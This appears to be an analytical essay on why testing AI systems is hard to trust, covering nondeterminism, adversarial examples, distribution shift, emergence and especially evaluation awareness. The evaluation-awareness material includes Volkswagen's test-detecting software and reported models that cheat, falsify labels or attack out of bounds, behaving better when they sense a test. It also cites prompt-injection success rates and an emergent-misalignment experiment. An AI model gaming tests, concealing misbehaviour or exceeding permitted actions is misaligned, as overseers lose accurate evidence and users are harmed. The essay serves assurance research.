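Random variation in testing has to match random variation in service. A developer who tests at temperature 0 and sells the system at 0.7 has tested a different system. Tests on a quiet server at night sample the wrong batch sizes, and tests on a single date sample only one version of the hidden instructions. Cooper and colleagues reserve the word "stochastic" for variation that probability theory can describe, and warn that some variation from software and hardware doesn't qualify. Server load might be an example, since it can shift with a product launch or a public holiday. If so, the operational profile has to include it, or the developer has to use repeatable arithmetic to remove its effect on outputs.

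Developers often respond to nondeterminism by running every test several times. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated how much this helps. With *N* problems and *R* runs of each, the variance of a model's score is

(*b* + *w*/*R*) / *N*,

where *b* measures how much the chance of success differs from problem to problem, and *w* measures how much the result varies between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the *w* part, but more problems reduce both.

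One study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. By the study's formula, using about a third more problems, with one run of each, would narrow the typical model's interval by the same amount. The study used one benchmark and a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures. The paper also warns against counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate tests, which makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems.

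Most of the failures in that experiment were deterministic, which can make them harder to deal with. Running the random system in the table three times and taking the majority answer lowers its failure rate to about three in a million. The deterministic system's failure rate stays the same, because it repeats the same wrong answer each time. The blog post *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* adds that users are more likely to notice a mistake that changes from run to run than one that is always the same.

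### Rare failures on a known input

Chance matters much more when the claim is about particular inputs than when it is about an average. If a deterministic chatbot refuses a dangerous request once, it will refuse the same request every time. If a random one complies 1% of the time, a tester who tries once has a 99% chance of missing the failure. By the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule, the tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting a dangerous answer, and with thousands of users, some will get one by accident.

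Nondeterminism makes it harder to assure a system by covering every input. An engineer could check the 41-number battery alarm on all million combinations of its inputs because one run of each was enough. If its outputs varied at random, the engineer would need 299 runs of each, or 299 million in total, and would still be likely to catch only failures that happen at least 1% of the time on a given combination. Proof would also be harder, because it would have to cover every possible random draw as well as every input.

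If the arithmetic is repeatable, a tester can treat the seed as one more input and explore inputs and seeds together. A developer could restrict a system to ten fixed seeds, so that running an input once with each seed would show everything the system could do with it. Repeatability also helps attackers, because a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards is more useful if it works every time, as *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out.

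### Incidents, new versions and swapped models

When a system does harm, investigators want to reproduce the failure. Suppose the eight "New York City" completions had been wrong drug doses. An investigator who ran the same prompt 100 times, on a server with a similar load, would have a 45% chance of never seeing the error. To reproduce one of the eight exactly, the investigator might need every request that shared the server at the time, and the operator may have no right to keep those requests. Qin and colleagues add that a reply can depend on which earlier results the server had kept in memory.

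A log of the original reply still proves that the error happened, but an investigator who can't repeat the error can't easily find its cause by changing one thing at a time, or check that a repair works. Making the arithmetic repeatable and recording the seed, the software version and the full instructions, including the date, would solve most of this. Customers often can't do this themselves. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most commercial services either don't let users set a seed or don't keep results repeatable when their equipment changes.

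Nondeterminism also makes versions hard to compare. If a new version fails a test that the old one passed, the update may have introduced a fault, or the old version may have been lucky. If runs are repeatable, the difference must come from the update, but that is little evidence of which version is better overall. Zhou and colleagues could not reliably rank 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard, and most of that uncertainty came from having only 99 problems.

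Varying replies also make it harder to check that the model in service is the one the engineers tested. Unlike the owner of a pump, who can check which software is installed, the user of an online model sees only its replies. If the replies were fully repeatable, the user could send a few prompts and compare the answers with a published list. Because they vary, the user has to collect many and look for a statistical difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that a provider can defeat such tests by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, and that no software-only method works reliably against a provider determined to cheat.

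Honest providers can fail these checks too. According to *CertClaim* (2026), many methods compare a service with the claimed model in a single standard set-up, so changing the hidden instructions or sampling settings can make the same model look like a different one. Repeatable arithmetic would not prevent that. Zhao and colleagues' method, for instance, guarantees the same output only with the same hardware, software and number format. A list of reference answers would therefore work only if the provider disclosed its exact set-up and kept to it.

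*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers secure hardware the strongest remedy. The hardware produces a cryptographic record of the program and weights it has loaded, and the user compares this with a record of the tested version. The check doesn't use the model's replies, so it works just as well when the model samples at random.

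## Unpredictability: when test results do not carry over to use

A program can give the same answer every time and still surprise everyone who uses it. When engineers call a system unpredictable, they usually mean that the situations they tested are a poor guide to the ones they didn't. That can happen because:

- the system reacts sharply to tiny changes in its input
- people use it in situations that the tests left out
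- training left its behaviour open in ways that the test score doesn't reveal
- the system behaves differently in a test

Better-chosen tests can do a lot about most of these, but they may achieve nothing against a system that responds to the test itself.

### Tiny changes that flip an answer

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that a neural network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixels by less than 1% of the brightness range, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person would see the same picture.

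Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of typical size *w*. If someone moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε × *w* × *n*.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. In a weighted sum of that many inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score if they all push it the same way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. It typically changes the score by only ε × *w* × √*n*, about 388 times less, where ε is the size of each change, *w* is the typical size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for this to work. So a tester who adds random noise to a picture and sees the label hold has learned very little about the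 most damaging change of that size.

Sensitivity does not by itself undermine a claim about the failure rate in ordinary use. If the tests are a random sample of real uses, flipped answers will appear in testing about as often as in use. Sensitivity becomes an obstacle when the claim covers every input, or when someone is searching for inputs that cause failures.

Years of work have reduced the problem but not removed it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura raised the best accuracy under attack to about 74% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures where accuracy without an attack is close to 100% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Oriented Alignment Studies*, 2024). They estimated that people would label only about 90% of the altered pictures correctly, because some no longer look like their labels.

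For language models that act on a user's behalf, the comparable danger is a few words planted in a long web page or file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the testing company Gray Swan on 1,810 such attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. The Gray Swan and OpenAI results for Astra differ partly because they come from different sets of attacks, and partly because an attacker with 15 tries needs only one success.

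Conventional software can be just as abrupt. In an analogue device such as an amplifier, a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, so engineers can measure a few values and infer those in between. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineer David Parnas pointed out that digital systems lack this continuity. Changing one bit can send a program down another branch. In 1994, for example, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because five entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel estimated that this affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so nearly any test would have passed.

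The scores that a typical neural network computes before it picks a label are, as it happens, continuous. If the right label leads by a margin *m*, and the lead can't shrink by more than *L* for each unit of change in the input, the label can't flip within a distance of *m*/*L*. But for large networks, the values of *L* that anyone can prove are usually so big that the safe distance is useless. (Proofs of local robustness get better results by working outwards from one input at a time.)

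Regulators still approved plenty of discontinuous software. Engineers could see where its output would jump, as with the ten-line battery rule, but opacity prevents them from seeing this in a learned system.

### Use that differs from the tests

Statistical testing assumes that the tests are a random sample from the operational profile. Differences between the two can affect accuracy even when they are too slight for anyone to identify. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered new test pictures for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures.

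The gap can also have an obvious source, such as a change of hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two US institutions. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

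An assessor can sometimes correct for differences between test and service conditions. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night (invented figures). If 1% of the test encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is about one in 5,000. If 30% of the encounters in service happen at night, the same detector misses about one in 325. An assessor who kept separate counts for day and night can calculate the service rate by changing the weights. This doesn't work for snow if the tests included none, because there is no count to reweight.

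This problem also occurs outside machine learning. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its first launch in June 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Every earlier flight had been a fair test of the software on that rocket, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number grew too large for the 16 bits reserved for it and the guidance system shut down.

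In aviation, one proposed defence is to keep checking the inputs during flight. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a camera system that spots other aircraft. It calls it an "essential prerequisite" that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development, because guarantees about unseen data hold only then. It also calls for developers to show that performance carries over from the computers used for training to those on the aircraft.

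A monitor of this kind can detect a picture unlike any in the training data, but it won't detect a familiar-looking input whose right answer has changed, as with the loan applicants after a recession.

Developers also deliberately make some tests differ from ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Results from such tests can support the claim that one model handles hard cases better than another, but they don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. That comparison has limits too, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

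### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random choices made in training. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions that swapped the subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

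The standard score barely reflects how a copy handles swapped sentences because the test contains few of them. If they made up one question in 1,000, a copy that got them all wrong would lose only a tenth of a percentage point.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They meant that the training process does not fully determine the system's behaviour, which can happen even when people have written careful requirements. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, whose accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on the standard test but by more than two points on pixelated pictures. Systems that read medical images diverged similarly, for instance when pictures came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

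*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models across many changes of data and found that models with higher scores on the standard test usually also scored higher on the changed data, often in a nearly linear relationship. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found cases where models with higher standard scores did worse on the changed data. A standard score is therefore often a fair way to choose between models, but it is weak evidence of how a particular model will behave in new conditions.

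If the tests match the use, underspecification does not weaken a claim about the failure rate. Two models that both pass 2,995 randomly sampled uses have the same upper bound on the failure rate, even if they would fail on different inputs. Underspecification becomes a problem when conditions shift, or when a developer retrains the model and assumes from an unchanged score that the replacement behaves like the original. In both cases the remedy is to test the situations where the models might behave differently, which someone first has to identify.

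### Volkswagen's laboratory manners

US regulators used to approve a car's emissions largely on laboratory tests, in which the car ran on rollers and followed a published driving schedule. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected these tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

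Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed laboratory tests.

The software was deterministic, did not learn, and contained only what people had written. It was a black box to the regulators, but it wasn't opaque. Contag, Li and colleagues later located the code responsible in the engine computer's software (*How They Did It*, 2017). Analysis of the design or operating experience would have exposed the deception. The laboratory results concealed it. A dirty car was about as likely as a clean one to produce a clean result, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure such a result had close to zero weight as evidence.

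### Why more of the same tests don't help

Let *q*ₜ be a system's failure rate in tests and *q*ᵤ its failure rate in use. If an assessor estimates the second from *n* tests, the average squared error is

*q*ₜ(1 − *q*ₜ)/*n* + (*q*ᵤ − *q*ₜ)².

Increasing *n* reduces the first term, which is sampling error, but not the second, which doesn't depend on *n*. Volkswagen's cars, for example, would have kept passing the emissions test on the rollers even if it had been repeated a thousand more times.

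A shift in conditions also produces that second term, but the tester can reduce it by testing on night scenes or at another hospital. When the system responds to being tested, each added test contains the same cue that let the system recognize the earlier ones, and the tester may not know what that cue is.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd use a scheme from the economist Sheila Dow that distinguishes the integrity of evidence from its validity. Confidence intervals describe integrity. Validity concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant enough to support a probability at all, which a narrow interval doesn't establish.

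OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports tests by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. The 95% interval is narrow, roughly 0.10% to 0.27%. But Apollo found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this and the short time it had for testing (three days). Ten times as many runs would have cut the interval to about a third of its width, but would not have addressed Apollo's objection.

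What if a system recognises only some of its tests? Suppose it recognises a share *a* of them and never fails on those. Then *n* tests without a failure count as only (1 − *a*)*n*, and the 3/*p* rule becomes

*n* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *a*)*p*).

To support a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses, the assessor needs about 6,000 tests without a failure if the system recognises half of them, and 300,000 if it recognises 99%. The first figure is only twice what would be needed if the system recognised none. If it recognises every test, no number is enough. This calculation assumes that the assessor knows what share of the tests the system recognises and that the unrecognised tests are typical. Tests involving serious temptation or danger probably look more staged than the rest, so the most important tests may provide the least evidence.

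### How often language models notice

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on transcripts of a chat. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a related finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood exactly what a test of its alignment was for.

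A model can also represent the difference internally without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read the activations of six models. For each model, the best one separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7. As with the classifier for a user's politics, this result doesn't show that the models used the information.

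The ability seems to grow with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it rises with model size along a power law, though the models studied were modest ones such as Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights. The developers' own reports from 2026 show the same direction. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had, and the figures for larger models have risen too:

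| Model and setting | What counted as awareness | Rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's scenarios, at a high reasoning setting | Its written reasoning mentions a test | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra on replayed tasks from OpenAI's staff | Its written reasoning shows awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% | 36% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

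Astra's rate in Apollo's scenarios reached 50.6% at its maximum reasoning setting. The rows measure different things, so they can't show whether one company's model is more aware than the other's.

The Anthropic figure comes closest to measuring an effect, because the audit counts a transcript only if interpretability tools connect the awareness to something the model did. But the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company's system card gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. This omission is serious, because an assessor who knows that 43% of the transcripts are affected, but not how, can't correct the test results or even tell whether they are too favorable.

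### What it does to behaviour

A model that notices it is being tested may behave no differently, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Measurements so far differ on the direction of that influence.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two researchers at OpenAI, studied long tasks in which a model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compares decisions made in tests with similar decisions made in real use. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests.

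Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that the task was a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed when working for a real user.

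Another experiment had a more familiar result. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with one added line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
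| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An assessor who used only the version with the line would have thought Fable 5.2 about five times more honest than it was without the line. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also gives a hint about what the benchmark measures, so the drop may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test changes little.

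Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo said it couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic stood by its assessment of the model as safe but called for more realistic tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card in which researchers suppressed features inside the model, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, although suppressing a feature may disturb other things the model uses it for.

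In OpenAI's replayed tasks, by contrast, voiced awareness explained none of the improvement from one model to the next. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network, with simulated internet access that the instructions did not clearly forbid. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It also often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described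 parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted out of bounds. A model's stated belief that it is in a test therefore does not guarantee that its actions are harmless.

Anyone who suspected Volkswagen's trick at least knew that true emissions would be higher than the test showed. But a language model's test results can be better or worse than its performance in use, so an assessor can't treat them even as a worst case.

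### Realistic tests, monitoring and internals

After the Volkswagen scandal, regulators began requiring new car models in the EU to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable instruments, as well as the laboratory test. The road test took effect in 2017 and at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The claim being tested is that the car is clean on the road, so a car that runs cleanly whenever it detects a road satisfies it.

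The nearest equivalent for a language model is to replay real use, a method that *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes. The developer takes past conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening of each, and has the new model write what comes next. OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 cases of misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking, and none that looked like part of a broader plan. By the 3/*p* rule, finding no such plans in 54,218 tasks means they occur in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks, provided the monitor would have recognised one and future tasks resemble past ones.

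The replay is still a simulation, in which another model invents many of the responses that Astra's tools would have returned. When a judge model had to identify the real record in a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. However, that traffic came from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra itself. OpenAI found almost identical rates in replayed and real traffic when it used a broader measure that counts any reasoning about grading or monitoring.

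For the most serious claims, test conditions will always differ somewhat from real use. A test of whether a system would cause a disaster has to make the disaster impossible, and a capable enough system might notice that. Replay also depends on private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't see, so often only the company whose product is being assessed has access to the most relevant evidence.

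Monitoring a system in service avoids most of this because the situations are real. But people are exposed to the risk in the meantime, and monitoring works only if the monitor can recognise misbehaviour. A skipped safety check or a deleted file shows up in the record of what a model did, but deliberately mediocre research looks much like honest failure. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can sometimes tell the two apart, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. Astra was also better at following rules about how to write its reasoning, succeeding in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

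The remaining option is to examine the system's internals, as researchers eventually did with the engine software. For a language model, a classifier trained on activations can estimate when the model represents its situation as a test, and suppressing the features involved can show how it behaves without that representation. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any such measure requires data from deployment, which is the evidence that was missing. A classifier that works on known examples may fail on a model that represents its situation differently. At present, this kind of evidence can more easily show that a test result is suspect than that it is sound.

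OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring, replay and adversarial audits. Combining them makes sense because they have partly different weaknesses, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of scrutiny could make the results of several of them misleading at once.

An assessor can also choose a claim that doesn't depend on what the model believes, such as the £100 payment limit, which conventional code enforces both in tests and in use.

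## Emergence

A payment limit enforced by ordinary code protects people only from a harm that somebody thought of. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes a concern about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". If harmful behaviour can appear without anyone having specified or predicted it, assurance may seem impossible. Whether it is depends on what "emergent" means, because people use the word for three things:

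- Safety depends on how a system's parts work together, so evidence about each part isn't enough.
- A large model can do something that smaller ones couldn't, so predictions from the smaller ones fail.
- A model behaves in ways that nobody trained it to, so assessors may not know what to test.

### Sound parts, unsafe whole

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls safety an emergent property of a whole system. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes by testing it on a bench, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Similarly, firing a gun is more dangerous in a crowded shopping mall than in an empty desert, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

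One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced stray signals, as expected. The software, built as its engineers had been instructed, treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so an estimate of the chance of a crash based on their failure rates would have left out the cause.

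Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many well-known disasters to working parts that interacted badly, sometimes after one part had failed. Their list includes Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Ariane 5, the 737 MAX crashes and the Horizon scandal, none of which involved machine learning.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more parts.

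AI agents that work in groups raise the same problem. An assessor who tested only one of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 could not have seen them coordinate. The comparison with the lander is imperfect, because nobody has shown that each agent would have behaved acceptably alone.

Drawing on the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads quickly between parts. He thought people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

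Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backup and protective devices. These do add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

But designers can also remove interactions. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The equivalent for AI agents might be to let them communicate only through a channel that ordinary code controls, though someone would then have to check that the agents had not found another channel.

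This kind of emergence therefore doesn't rule out assurance, but it requires a claim about the whole system and evidence that covers the interactions. The FAA already judges aircraft software this way. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, looks for unsafe interactions, including those with people and organisations. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to an AI system that monitors prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Bloomfield and Rushby still want new hazard analysis methods designed for AI.

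### Abilities that appear with scale

In machine learning, "emergence" usually refers to abilities that appear as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights). LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

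Another example is the Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the standard set-up, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed. An assessor who had accepted their explanation might have wrongly argued that models of this type could never do the task.

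Wei and colleagues also noted that gradual progress can look like a sudden jump if a test gives no credit for partly correct answers. On six of their tasks, small models scored close to chance, but the probability they gave to the right answer already rose with model size.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this into a general explanation. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent (which they acknowledge is only roughly true). The chance of getting everything right is then

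*p*ᴸ.

For a task of ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last goes from almost nothing to near certainty. A small test exaggerates the jump. With 100 questions, a model in the first row has a 91% chance of getting none right and appearing to lack the ability completely.

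Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option.

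Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a smooth score can improve when the ability hasn't. One such score is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). Suppose two models ignore the question. One always puts 97% on option A and 1% on each of the other three, and the other puts 25% on every option. If the right answers are spread evenly across the options, both models are right a quarter of the time, but their Brier scores are 1.44 and 0.75. The second model scores much better, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

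Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls below a certain level, even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also cites a third view, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of abilities as contested.

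Both sides could be right about different tasks. The dispute matters less for assurance than it might seem, because many harms are all-or-nothing. A break-in, for example, fails if the hacker completes only nine of its ten steps. A score that improves smoothly may make progress easier to forecast, but on long tasks a small error in forecasting accuracy per step becomes a large error in the predicted chance of success. Over 100 steps, an accuracy of 0.98 per step gives a 13% chance of success, 0.99 gives 37%, and 0.999 gives 90%.

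### Forecasting abilities before training

Developers can usually predict a larger model's loss from smaller models, but it is harder to predict what the larger model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, reversed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

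The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. Measuring loss on a different set of texts could reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues relied on two existing sets of models, and they think better methods may overcome some of these problems.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. But the network extrapolates from accuracy observed earlier in training, so it can't make predictions before training starts. An average can also hide the surprises that an assessor cares about most. Missing a jump of 60 percentage points on one task would add only 0.9 points to the average error across all 66.

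Even the trend in loss can change. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models and proposed loss as a common measure for safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Anyone who extended the old trend would have expected one year's decline at the new rate to take about seven years.

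Loss also misses much of what developers do after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Chinese outlet 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives figures from Anthropic's comparison:

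| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index of general capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 would rank as the most capable of the four models by loss alone. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accounts for later training by estimating the level the best models reach after it, rather than a single expected score. This estimate is more useful to an assessor because a safety claim depends on how capable a model might turn out to be.

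Poor forecasts undermine claims that a developer makes before training, such as "the next model won't be able to help anyone build a weapon, so our present security is good enough". They don't prevent anyone from testing the model after it is trained. PaLM's success on Word in Context surprised people who had studied smaller models, but anyone with access to PaLM could discover it by running the test. Developers can also test a model at intervals during training.

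Testers still have to draw out what the model can do. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A tester who gave up on the technique after trying it on small models would have underestimated the large ones.

### Emergent misalignment

In an experiment first published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

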